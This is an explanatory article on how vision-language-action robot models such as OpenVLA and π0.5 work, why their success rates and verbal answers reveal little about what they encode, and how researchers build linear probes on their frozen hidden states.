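# Probing vision-language-action robot models: reading from the internal layers what the motor commands do not show

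## How a vision-language-action model turns images and instructions into motor commands

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the eggplant into the pot", and outputs the numbers that drive the motors. Developers usually start with a vision-language model (VLM), a network that has already learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Some VLAs can now fold laundry or tidy a kitchen that was not in their training data.

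Most VLAs output only motor values, so researchers can't begin by asking them what they have learned, as they can with a language model. Instead, they record the numbers the network computes between receiving an image and producing a motor command. They then test what they can predict from those numbers, such as where the bowl is, whether the gripper holds it, or which object the instruction named. This method is called probing, and it is easier to understand once you know where the numbers come from.

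### One control step

Many probing studies use OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts). Its control step is among the simplest for this kind of model. The model receives one camera image and the instruction. It keeps no record of earlier images, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025).

OpenVLA processes the image with two vision encoders. SigLIP supplies features that represent what things are, and DINOv2 adds finer spatial detail. Each encoder divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of 256 patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for every patch. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), OpenVLA joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small network called the projector converts the result into the format the language model uses for words. A tokenizer splits the instruction into tokens,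 which are pieces of text about the length of a short word, and each of these also gets a vector. The language model then receives the image patches and the pieces of text as tokens in a single sequence.

The sequence then passes through Llama 2, a language model from Meta that makes up most of OpenVLA's backbone (the pretrained VLM inside a VLA). Llama 2 has 32 transformer layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a small network then transforms the vector. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called a hidden state, or activation. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, count 33 hidden states per token, one entering the first layer and one after each layer, each with 4,096 numbers. The 256 image tokens alone therefore produce about 35 million numbers at every step, many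 of them surely redundant, while the final motor command has seven.

Three of the seven shift the gripper's position, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. The robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle starts again. *OpenVLA* (2024) reports about six cycles a second on a desktop graphics card.

### Motor values as vocabulary entries

A language model picks its next word from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA has to represent continuous motor values as vocabulary entries. For each of the seven values, it divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. If it used the full range from minimum to maximum, a few extreme movements could widen every bin and make the commands less precise.

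If the range for one value runs from -1 to 1, each bin is 2/256, or about 0.0078, wide. A motor value of 0.30 is 1.30 above the bottom of the range, and 1.30 divided by 0.0078125 is 166.4, so the value falls in bin 166, counting from 0. Converting bin 166 back to a motor value gives the middle of the bin, 0.3008. The rounding error is less than 0.001 here and never more than about 0.004 for values inside the range.

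Llama 2's tokenizer had only 100 spare entries, too few for 256 bins, so OpenVLA's developers overwrote the 256 entries that the tokenizer used least. Each overwritten entry became an action token, which stands for one bin of a motor value instead of a rare piece of text. OpenVLA generates seven action tokens in a row, each depending on those before it, as a language model generates text.

### Action experts and flow matching

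The other common design keeps the vocabulary unchanged and adds a separate network for movement. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that joins a 3-billion-parameter backbone, PaliGemma, to a 300-million-parameter "action expert". The expert attends to what the backbone has computed from the instruction and two or three camera images, and also receives the robot's joint angles. It outputs the next 50 actions together, which cover one second of movement at the model's top rate of 50 commands per second.

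The expert produces the chunk by flow matching, a method that starts with random numbers and refines them into an action. For example, suppose the demonstrator's value for one motor command was 0.30 and the random draw was -0.70. During training, the two are blended in some proportion and the blend is fed to the expert, which is trained to output the direction from the noise to the demonstrated value, here 0.30 - (-0.70) = +1.00. The blend is $\tau A + (1-\tau)\epsilon$, where $A$ is the demonstrated chunk, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\tau$ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise).

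When the robot is working, there is no demonstration to follow. The expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the direction it currently predicts. With perfect predictions, the value in the example would go from -0.70 to -0.60, then to -0.50, and reach 0.30 on the tenth step. The expert updates all the values of all 50 actions together and predicts the direction again at each step. One advantage is that different random starts can lead to different good movements. If people sometimes grasp a mug by the handle and sometimes by the rim, the model can reproduce either grasp, whereas an average of the two might miss the mug.

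In this design, a probe can read from either the backbone or the expert. The backbone processes the images and the instruction once per chunk, and the software stores the results. The expert's hidden states change over all ten refinement steps.

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) first trained the successor, π0.5, to emit discrete action tokens and added the action expert only in a second stage. Given a broad command like cleaning a kitchen, π0.5 first writes a short sub-task as text ("pick up the plate") and then generates movements for that sub-task. The text states the next thing to do but does not describe what the model has perceived. On the company's two-armed mobile robots, a single action has 18 or 19 values rather than seven.

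Some models mix these designs. OpenVLA-OFT, introduced in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, keeps OpenVLA's backbone but replaces the action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous values. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most backbones in the field have between 2 and 4 billion parameters, so OpenVLA's is relatively large.

### What the training rewards

Robotics researchers call any rule that maps observations to actions a policy, and a VLA is a policy that learns mostly by imitation. People steer a robot through a task by remote control, the software records images and movements, and training adjusts the model to make the recorded movements more probable. In the notation of the π0.5 paper the objective is

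$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $o_t$ for the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ for the actions that the demonstrator took next. OpenVLA's version of this compares predicted with demonstrated action tokens, and only action tokens count towards the loss, the error score that training reduces. Its developers ran through 970,000 recorded episodes 27 times.

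No term in that loss depends on a description of the scene, a fact about the objects or an estimate of whether the attempt is going well. A model could score perfectly without representing any of these in a form that a person would recognise. It may well represent some of them anyway, because knowing whether the gripper already holds the bowl helps a lot in predicting the demonstrator's next move. Probing is a way to check which of them, if any, the model represents.

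Not all training is pure imitation of movement. π0.5 also trained on image captions, questions and answers about pictures, and object locations. Its successor π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) learned partly from failed attempts. Many of its training episodes came with labels giving a quality score from 1 to 5, the length of the episode, and the segments where the robot made a mistake. At run time, the operator asks for high quality and no mistakes. These labels are inputs, so the model does not have to predict them.

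Web pretraining is supposed to supply what the robot recordings lack. *OpenVLA* notes that the largest robot datasets hold between 100,000 and a million examples, which is tiny compared with the data used to train a VLM. Researchers hope that a policy that has learned about staplers and aubergines from captions will pick one up on request, even if no robot demonstration included one. Some evidence supports this. When Black and colleagues left the web data out of π0.5's training, performance on household chores did not change by a statistically significant amount, but the robot became significantly worse at following instructions about kinds of object absent from its robot data. RT-2-X, a closed 55-billion-parameter VLA trained on web and robot data together, beat OpenVLA on tasks that required concepts from the internet, while OpenVLA did as well or better on the rest. It is less clear how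 much general knowledge survives when the later training uses only robot data, a question the next section returns to.

### The models that researchers can open

π0.7 appeared in April 2026 with a 4-billion-parameter backbone and an action expert of 860 million. Gradients, the signals by which training corrects the weights, do not flow from its expert back into its backbone, so the backbone learns from discrete action tokens while the expert learns to read the result. In the same month NVIDIA (2026) released GR00T N1.7, an open model for humanoid robots. NVIDIA gives its size as 3 billion parameters and its robot training data as roughly 32,000 hours of real and 8,000 hours of simulated recordings. Newer VLAs have followed, among them Qwen-VLA, which *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites.

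World-action models are related to vision-language-action models but also learn to predict future video, on the theory that predicting how a scene will change helps a network act in it. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two of them in *Encoded but Not in Control*. LingBot-VA predicts future video frames along with its actions, while FastWAM learns from video during training but skips the video prediction when it controls the robot.

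Researchers have done most of their probing on OpenVLA and π0.5 because a probe needs the model's hidden states, and getting those requires access to the weights. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) calls OpenVLA the first fully open-source VLA of its size. Physical Intelligence's code repository *openpi* provides weights for π0 and π0.5, though it supports only the flow-matching output for π0.5. Lu and colleagues also chose their test tasks based on availability, since a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on those tasks was ready to download. Results from OpenVLA and π0.5 may not carry over to π0.7 or to world-action models, whose training differs in ways that could matter.

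### Rollouts, success rates and LIBERO

Researchers evaluate a policy by letting it act. A rollout is one attempt at a task, in which the policy sees the results of its own movements and responds to them. The success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task. On one of its robots, OpenVLA tested each model with 170 rollouts, ten for each of 17 tasks. Testing on real robots takes people, hardware and time, so much of the work is done in simulation.

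The usual simulator benchmark is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which was built to study how robots learn one task after another. It has 130 tabletop tasks, with 50 human demonstrations for each. Each task's goal is a set of logical statements, such as On(bowl, plate), and the simulator automatically ends the rollout as a success when all of them are true. Probing studies often use four suites of ten tasks each. Jiang and colleagues ran π0.5, GR00T N1.7, FastWAM and LingBot-VA on all four, and the last column gives the lowest and highest success rate among these policies.

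| Suite | What stays the same | What differs between tasks | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | The objects; a bowl must go on a plate | Which of two identical bowls, told apart by location | 97.7–98.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | The motion: pick up and place | The object to move | 98.2–100% |
| LIBERO-Goal | The objects and their layout | What to do with them | 97.0–98.0% |
| LIBERO-Long (LIBERO-10) | Nothing in particular | Objects, layouts and goals, over longer tasks | 92.4–98.5% |

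LIBERO scores are now so close to the maximum that the benchmark can hardly rank current policies. It is still convenient for probing because the simulator provides the exact position of every object at every moment, and a probe's predictions can be checked against those positions.

### Decodable, shown in behaviour, used

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a chosen property from a weighted sum of the hidden-state values at one layer of a frozen model, one whose weights stay fixed. The property is decodable from that layer if the probe predicts it better than a stated baseline on data it was not trained on.

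Decodability is a fact about the hidden states and the probe, and does not by itself establish what the robot does or why. For example, a robot may face a table with ketchup and milk on it and be instructed to pick up the ketchup. If a probe on a middle layer correctly outputs "ketchup", the instructed object is decodable. If the arm goes to the ketchup, the information also appears to show in behaviour. But the arm might have gone there whatever the instruction said, perhaps because every training episode with this arrangement of objects ended with the ketchup in the gripper. The policy uses the information only if changing it inside the model changes the action to match. In this example, replacing the hidden states that carry "ketchup" with those that carry "milk" should make the arm head for the milk.

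A probe can read information from a policy's layers even when the robot doesn't act on it. Jiang and colleagues found policies in which a probe could identify the newly instructed object from the layers while the arm reached for a different one. A policy may also use information that a linear probe misses because a weighted sum can't pick it out.

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, make a related distinction between probing, which reads a representation, and steering, which alters it to change the physical outcome in a chosen direction. The direction matters because almost any large disturbance of the hidden states will make a robot arm do something else. If the arm merely flails after the swap from ketchup to milk, the experimenter learns very little about whether the policy was using the object's name.

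## Why motor outputs and success rates do not show what the model knows

Researchers usually test what a language model knows by giving it a question or a sentence with a gap and marking the reply. Lu and colleagues call this prompt-based probing and argue that it does not work for VLAs, because VLAs output no language tokens. They instead use linear probes, which can also test each layer separately. Their argument against prompting holds for some VLAs but not all.

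### Models that can still answer in words

OpenVLA-OFT outputs motor values rather than words, because a small network converts its hidden states directly into them. OpenVLA's architecture allows it to produce words, since its vocabulary is still text apart from the entries that now serve as action tokens. RT-2, an earlier VLA from Google, also expressed its actions as tokens, and its developers trained it on web data and robot movements together. π0.5 writes a sub-task in words before it moves.

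In practice, robot training often ruins a model's text output. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions of PaliGemma and two VLAs built on it, π0.5 and π0-FAST (a relative of π0 that outputs discrete action tokens). In the table, the VQAv2 column covers a benchmark of questions about photographs, the next column covers questions about the state of objects in robot scenes, and the last gives success on three LIBERO suites. The final two rows are hybrids, explained below.

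| Model | VQAv2 accuracy | Object-state questions | LIBERO Spatial / Goal / Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 44.4% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 15.5% | 70.0 / 82.0 / 88.0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 8.8% | 88.0 / 90.0 / 96.0% |
| π0.5 merged with PaliGemma, one coefficient per direction | 48.7% | 32.3% | 89.3 / 88.1 / 93.3% |
| π0.5 merged with PaliGemma, one coefficient per layer | 38.2% | 43.4% | 6.2 / 2.9 / 3.7% |

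The score for π0.5 is surprising because its training included captions and questions about pictures. It got nothing right on two other kinds of question about robot scenes, those about spatial relations and object attributes. But a low score does not prove that the model no longer recognises what is in the picture. When asked for captions, π0.5 produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot", which name things in the scene without describing it. Such fragments earn little credit on a benchmark, even if the model recognised the pan.

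*Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the damage to the mismatch between robot data and the text and images of pretraining. If developers assign motor values to a VLM's least likely tokens, the VLM has to learn outputs it almost never produced before, which usually involves retraining all of its weights. Hancock and colleagues instead wrote the movements as ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". This let them train with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights in place and learns a small correction to them. Their model kept over 85% of the original VLM's performance on question-answering benchmarks, but it controls only the gripper's position and relies on a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to decide when each sub-task is finished.

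*ChatVLA* (2025) describes another model that can still answer questions. It was trained first on control and then with image-and-text data gradually added, and it scores 47.2% on MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images. Some VLAs, then, have no text output, some have text output that robot training has damaged, and a few can hold a conversation. Lu and colleagues' objection is strictly true only of the first kind, though in practice it also applies to most of the second.

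The hybrids in the table show how loosely text and control can be connected. Aissi and colleagues subtracted PaliGemma's weights from π0.5's, layer by layer, and split each difference into directions ranked by size. They then added the directions back to PaliGemma in adjustable amounts:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{VLM}} + \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma_k u_k v_k^{\top}$ is one direction of the weight change from robot training, and $\alpha_k$ is a learned coefficient between 0 (drop it) and 1 (keep it). The merged model answered 48.7% of the VQAv2 questions correctly, against 8.2% for π0.5, while its average success on the three suites fell only from 91.3% to 90.2%. A VLA's ability to answer questions can therefore rise by 40 percentage points with almost no effect on how well it controls the arm. This does not show that π0.5 already encoded the answers,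 since merging restores some of PaliGemma's original weights. When a single coefficient was used for each whole layer, the merged model answered 38.2% of the questions correctly but could barely do any of the tasks.

### Why a correct sentence is indirect evidence

Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* that when a VLA answers a question well, this shows only that its VLM part can still put the fact into words. It does not show that the VLA can use the fact when it chooses an action.

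A model with an action expert can name a distinction in words without acting on it, because text and movements are produced by different weights. The backbone's word-output layer produces text, while the expert reads the backbone through separate weights trained only to imitate movements. If no demonstration depended on telling a stapler from a hole punch, training did not push the expert to use that difference, even if the backbone can readily name both. A model may also steer correctly by a distinction that it can no longer express in words, so a wrong verbal answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the distinction.

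Questioning the original VLM, before any robot training, is even less direct, because the VLA has different weights. People do it anyway because they assume that a VLM that understands more will make a better robot policy. *VLM4VLA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption. It turned nine open VLMs into policies in the same minimal way, by adding one learnable token after the image and the instruction, and a small network that converted that token's final hidden state into a chunk of actions. The new parts made up less than 1% of the parameters. Every policy saw a single camera image, received no joint angles and trained under the same settings, so differences in performance should come mainly from the VLM.

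The results depended on the simulator. On Calvin, where a policy attempts sequences of five tasks, VLMs with better question-answering scores also made better policies. The Qwen models completed between 3.9 and 4.1 tasks per sequence on average, and Kosmos-2, the smallest VLM in the study, completed 3.1. Zhang and colleagues found no apparent correlation on the other two benchmarks, SimplerEnv and LIBERO-Long. Kosmos-2 had the highest success rate on SimplerEnv, at 60.4%, and came within a point of the best on LIBERO-Long. The largest model, a Qwen with about 30 billion parameters, succeeded 44.8% of the time on SimplerEnv and 46.8% on LIBERO-Long.

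Some of this may be noise, because each policy's SimplerEnv score comes from 96 rollouts and has a standard error of about five points. The question-answering scores are also not fully comparable, because PaliGemma and Kosmos-2 were tested on different tasks than the Qwen models. The LIBERO-Long results are less likely to be noise, since they come from 500 rollouts per policy.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changes the VLM's abilities directly. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL extra training on robot-related skills, such as pointing at locations and judging distances, or used versions that others had already trained. Training on one question set, built from 176,000 real robot trajectories, improved the model's score on that set's own test by 60%. Yet none of the specially trained VLMs made a better Calvin policy than the original, and most made a slightly worse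 one.

Pretraining still matters, since policies trained from scratch performed very poorly on Calvin and SimplerEnv. But the robot seems to need, most of all, visual features different from the VLM's. When Zhang and colleagues froze PaliGemma's vision encoder during robot training, the policy's Calvin score fell from 3.5 tasks to 0.5, while freezing the word embeddings made almost no difference. These results mean that a VLM's answers are a poor guide to how a robot built from it will behave. They don't measure what a VLA remembers, because the tasks require little general knowledge.

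### One success rate, several explanations

Watching the robot avoids this problem, because the action pathway has to produce the behavior. But success rates have a different problem, since Kachaev and colleagues divide success into perception, knowledge, control and environment, and note that very different mixtures of the four can produce the same rate.

A task with two objects shows this in its simplest form. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy goes for the right object and $g$ the probability that it then completes the movement. The success rate is

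$$S = q \times g.$$

A policy that always identifies the right object but completes only half of its grasps has $q = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, so it succeeds 50% of the time. A policy that guesses the object and is right half the time, but completes every grasp, has $q = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, and also succeeds 50% of the time. So does a policy with $q = 0.8$ and $g = 0.625$. The success rate gives only the product $qg$, so it cannot determine $q$ and $g$ separately, and running more rollouts only makes the estimate of that product more precise.

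Success rates can therefore greatly understate what a model knows. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) changed seven features of LIBERO scenes one at a time, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. When only the arm's starting pose changed, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%. Probably, π0 could still recognize a bowl but could not produce the right movement from an unfamiliar position.

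The obvious remedy is to record which object the policy went for as well as whether it finished the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a "grounding rate", the share of rollouts in which the gripper touches the object named in the instruction. On one set of tasks, the success rates of π0 and π0.5 differed by 10 percentage points (34.4% and 24.4%), but their grounding rates differed by more than 30 (70.9% and 39.3%). π0.5 was more likely than π0 to finish once it had reached the right object. Contact is a much better measure of the policy's choice than completion, though it is imperfect because a gripper can brush against something on its way or touch two objects in one attempt.

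### When the scene gives the task away

A success can also overstate what the model knows. In the earlier ketchup example, an arm that ignores the instruction and repeats what it always did in that scene still succeeds. Researchers call this a shortcut, because the policy scores well by relying on something that correlates with the right answer.

Policies can succeed on LIBERO by taking shortcuts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks reuse the instructions, objects, surroundings and goals of the training tasks, with only tiny changes in starting positions. They made larger changes to see what policies had learned. In one demonstration, the instruction was to put the salad dressing in a basket. The policy still went for the salad dressing when the instruction was replaced by "xxx". When alphabet soup took the dressing's place, it grasped the soup, and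 when the bottle was removed, it closed its gripper on empty air. These are individual examples, not rates, but success rates also fell sharply. Models that scored above 90% on standard LIBERO dropped to 0% under some changes of position or task. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects in the Goal suite, π0.5 still succeeded in 38% of rollouts, while OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in none.

A robot that fails to reach a bottle in a new place may have a control problem, so tests that change only the words give better evidence about language. When Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, success fell by an average of 25 points across ten models, a fairly mild effect, and by only 15.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT. That model might have understood the new wording, picked out a few keywords, or ignored the instruction. To find out, the researchers left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT did about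 as well as before on the Object suite. They also asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task.

OpenVLA-OFT seems to ignore the words, but that explanation does not fit every model. The original OpenVLA lost 50 points when the wording changed. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent policy, ABot-M0, also keeps a high score on reworded instructions, with 83.9% in the language category of LIBERO-Plus compared with 96.8% on standard LIBERO. Like OpenVLA-OFT's score, that figure is ambiguous by itself, because a reworded instruction still describes the task that the scene suggests.

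Fang and colleagues first ran three policies on LIBERO without any instruction. They then built LIBERO-CF, a set of 50 feasible tasks in LIBERO scenes that the policy had little or no training to do in those scenes. For each rollout, they recorded whether the policy touched the object named in the instruction and whether it completed the instructed task. They also recorded both results for the task the policy had learned in that scene. The LIBERO-CF columns are averages across its four suites.

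| Policy | LIBERO success, normal → no instruction | LIBERO-CF: touched the named object / completed the named task | LIBERO-CF: touched the original object / completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% → 69.1% | 4.7% / 0.4% | 83.6% / 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% → 18.5% | 28.8% / 9.6% | 63.0% / 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% → 51.7% | 30.8% / 13.2% | 65.6% / 60.9% |

The clearest case is OpenVLA-OFT, which completed more than two-thirds of LIBERO without an instruction. When given an instruction for a different task, it still did the original one in more than three-quarters of rollouts. Without an instruction, its success rate was 98.2% on the Object suite but only 10.0% on Goal, where only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. Fei and colleagues saw a marked drop for OpenVLA-OFT only on the Long suite, where Fang and colleagues measured 85.0%, so the pattern across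 suites may depend on the checkpoint or the test setup. π0's steep fall may mean that it relies on the instruction more than the other models do, or only that an empty instruction is an unusual input that disrupts its movements.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, tested which parts of an instruction policies fail to follow. They kept 40 original LIBERO tasks and added 59 new ones that start from exactly the same scenes, with 20 rollouts per task. If a scene has $k$ tasks, a policy that ignores the instruction does the same thing every time and can complete at most one of them. Its score therefore cannot exceed $1/k$, or 25% with four tasks, however skilled it is.

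π0.5 completed 93.8% of the original tasks and 21.4% of the new ones. It managed 29.3% when the instruction named a different object and 31.7% when it requested a drawer action instead. When the instruction named a different place to put the object, π0.5 succeeded in none of 260 rollouts. The scores for new objects were uneven too. In the Object suite, where other training tasks use the same kinds of item, it succeeded 37.7% of the time. In the Spatial suite, where training always involved moving a bowl, it succeeded in three of 160 attempts at moving a ramekin or a box of cookies. π0.5 doesn't ignore language entirely, then, but its response seems to depend on whether the new request resembles something it was trained to do. Jiang and colleagues have since found the same pull towards the original object in world-action models and on real robots.

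### What better behavioural tests can settle

One could argue that these studies solve the problem they expose by improving the behavioural tests. If a robot can guess the task from a familiar scene, researchers can use several instructions per scene. If grasping is unreliable, they can record which object the gripper approaches, or make the movement very easy. Kachaev and colleagues, for example, have the robot answer questions by placing a cube on one of two pictures.

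The reply is largely right. When a policy follows many different instructions in one scene at a rate well above the $1/k$ ceiling, the information must be in the model and must affect the action. A probe alone can't establish that the information affects the action.

Failure is much harder to interpret, because different causes can produce the same movement. Suppose the instruction names the ramekin and the arm goes to the bowl. Robot training may have erased the model's distinction between the two words. Or the model may still represent the word "ramekin" but be unable to find one in the image. Or it may have located the ramekin correctly but still moved the arm to the bowl, because that is the movement it learned for that scene in training. Each of these causes calls for a different repair.

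Retraining also reveals little about what the model represented before. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on a new task from 3.75% to 90% by training it on that task alone, which shows that the model could learn the movement, though they attribute the gain to memorisation. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, it reached 28% on the new ones, and when they included all 40 original tasks, it reached only 4%.

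Two further experiments by Fang and colleagues suggest that at least some of the information is present but unused. In the first, they removed the object that π0.5 had learned to pick up in each scene and kept the new instruction. The policy then touched the named object in 68.5% of rollouts, up from 39.3%. The familiar object may have been drawing the arm away from one the policy could otherwise have found, but with fewer objects on the table, even a policy that did not understand the instruction would touch the right one more often.

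The second experiment leaves the scene alone. Fang and colleagues ran the same policy with and without the instruction and exaggerated the difference between the two predicted actions:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

With $\omega = 1$ this is the ordinary policy, and larger values give the instruction more weight. Across LIBERO-CF, the change raised π0.5's rate of contact with the named object from 30.8% to 40.5% without any new training. Giving the instruction more weight would not have helped if the instruction had no effect on the predicted actions. In some of the failed rollouts, it had therefore probably shifted the movement in the right direction, but not far enough. The robot still did not touch the named object in almost 60% of rollouts, and for those the motor commands do not show whether the model lost the information or never used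 it.

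## Building a linear probe on a frozen robot policy

When a robot arm heads for the wrong object, researchers can use a linear probe to check whether the policy's hidden states still encode the right one. The method predates VLAs. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a linear classifier, which they called a probe, to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained it to identify the object in the picture from that layer's activations alone. Training changes only the probe's weights, so the network stays frozen.

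A linear probe tests whether a layer has made information easy to extract, which is a narrower question than whether the layer contains it. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong, while a probe after the last block got 31% wrong. The layers in between could not add information about the picture that the pixels lacked, but they rearranged it so that a weighted sum could pick out the object. Similarly, a robot's camera image nearly always contains the bowl's position in some form, and a probe tests whether a layer has made that position easy to extract.

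*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) extended the method from naming pictures to tracking a changing situation. The researchers gave two language models, BART and T5, texts that listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The probe had to recover each beaker's current contents from the hidden states, though no sentence stated them. On unseen texts, it got every fact right for about 75% of beakers, compared with 63% for a baseline that assumed nothing had changed.

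### Recording and labelling the rollouts

Lu and colleagues used this idea of describing a situation as a list of true or false statements to study OpenVLA. They ran the policy in simulation on the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, where the robot must put one of two black bowls on a plate, until it had completed each task five times. At every time step of these 50 successful episodes, they saved all 33 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, including the input to the first transformer layer, which they counted as layer 0.

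To get the correct answers for the probe, Lu and colleagues used "detector functions" that mark each statement 1 for true or 0 for false at every step, based on the simulator's true state. An object state has 224 statements, made by filling nine templates, such as "left of" or "open", with every suitable combination of objects. An action state has only 12, which cover what the gripper holds and where it should go next. The table gives some of the labels for two frames of one episode. In the first, the gripper is carrying the bowl, and in the second, the bowl has reached the plate.

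| Statement | Bowl in the air | Bowl on the plate |
|---|---|---|
| on-table(bowl_1) | 0 | 0 |
| on(bowl_1, plate_1) | 0 | 1 |
| grasped(bowl_1) | 1 | 1 |
| should-move-towards(bowl_1) | 0 | 0 |
| should-move-towards(plate_1) | 1 | 0 |

The label should-move-towards(plate_1) = 1 means that the task requires a move to the plate. The detector functions have no access to where the policy is heading, although the label and the policy's heading will nearly always agree in successful episodes. A probe that predicts this label may be reading the policy's next destination, or it may only be detecting that the gripper holds the bowl and the bowl isn't on the plate yet.

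Lu and colleagues paired each hidden state with the labels from the same time step, so the probe reads the present situation. Jeong and colleagues call this static probing because it does not predict how a particular action by the robot would change the situation.

Researchers can also skip the rollouts and feed recorded demonstrations through the frozen model, as Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) did in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. This takes less work, but demonstrations mostly contain situations that a competent operator gets into. When a policy drops the bowl or drifts off course, it reaches situations the probe wasn't trained on. The 50 OpenVLA episodes have a similar gap because Lu and colleagues kept only the successful ones.

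### Splitting the data and fitting the probe

Successive frames of an episode look almost identical. If researchers split the frames at random, nearly every test frame would have a close copy in the training data, and the probe could score well by memorising. Lu and colleagues therefore assigned whole episodes to either training or testing. This split fairly tests the probe on new episodes of familiar tasks, but not on new tasks, because with five episodes per task, most of the ten scenes probably appear in both sets.

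They then dropped every statement that was true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, such as the stove being on, which never happens in these tasks. They report that the filter also removed all the on-table statements, because most objects stay on the table. This is slightly puzzling, because on-table(bowl_1) changes from 1 to 0 in their example episode when the gripper lifts the bowl.

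For a hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, the probe computes

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sigma(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}).$$

Each row of $W$ holds 4,096 weights for one statement, and $\mathbf{b}$ holds one offset per statement. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns each weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If the sum for grasped(bowl_1) comes to 2.0, the probe gives the statement a probability of 0.88. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy,

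$$L = -\sum_j \big[\, y_j \log \hat{y}_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-\hat{y}_j) \,\big],$$

where $y_j$ is the correct label for statement $j$. With a probability of 0.88, the statement adds 0.13 to the loss if it is true and 2.13 if it is false, so confident mistakes cost the most.

Each of the 224 statements has its own row, so the probe does not have to choose among all $2^{224}$ combinations of true and false values. But because the rows are independent, the probe can predict that the bowl is on the plate and in the drawer at the same time.

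Lu and colleagues trained 66 probes, two per layer, one for object states and one for action states. Before filtering, a single object-state probe would have 917,728 parameters, or 4,097 for each statement, and only 50 episodes to learn from. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs can overfit, which would make its readings meaningless. Accuracy on the training episodes is therefore very weak evidence that a probe works.

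Lu and colleagues computed probe accuracy for each statement on the test episodes, then averaged it over all statements built from the same template. A high average can mean little, because a probe that always outputs "false" is right 98% of the time about a statement that is true in 2% of frames.

### Predicting continuous quantities

Positions, angles and motor values need a regression instead of a classifier. A common choice is ridge regression, which fits

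$$\min_{W,\mathbf{b}}\; \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{y}_i - W\mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{b} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared prediction error over the training examples. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Without the penalty, a regression with thousands of inputs can fit accidental details of a small dataset.

Researchers usually score the result with $R^2$, which compares the probe's errors with those of a constant guess at the mean:

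$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Suppose the gripper is at heights of 10, 20 and 30 cm in three test frames and the probe predicts 12, 20 and 28. The squared errors add up to 8, while guessing the mean of 20 every time would give 200, so $R^2$ is $1 - 8/200 = 0.96$. A probe that only matches the constant guess scores 0, and one that does worse, as can happen on unseen data, has a negative score.

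*Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses ridge probes to predict the seven motor values recorded in the data. With the paper's own training method, layer 22 gave the highest $R^2$, 0.60. Alain and Bengio's scores improved almost steadily with depth, but their probes predicted the same categories that the network was trained to output. A VLA is not trained to output bowl positions or grasp states, so there is no strong reason to expect the last layer to be the best place to read them. Researchers therefore train a probe at every layer.

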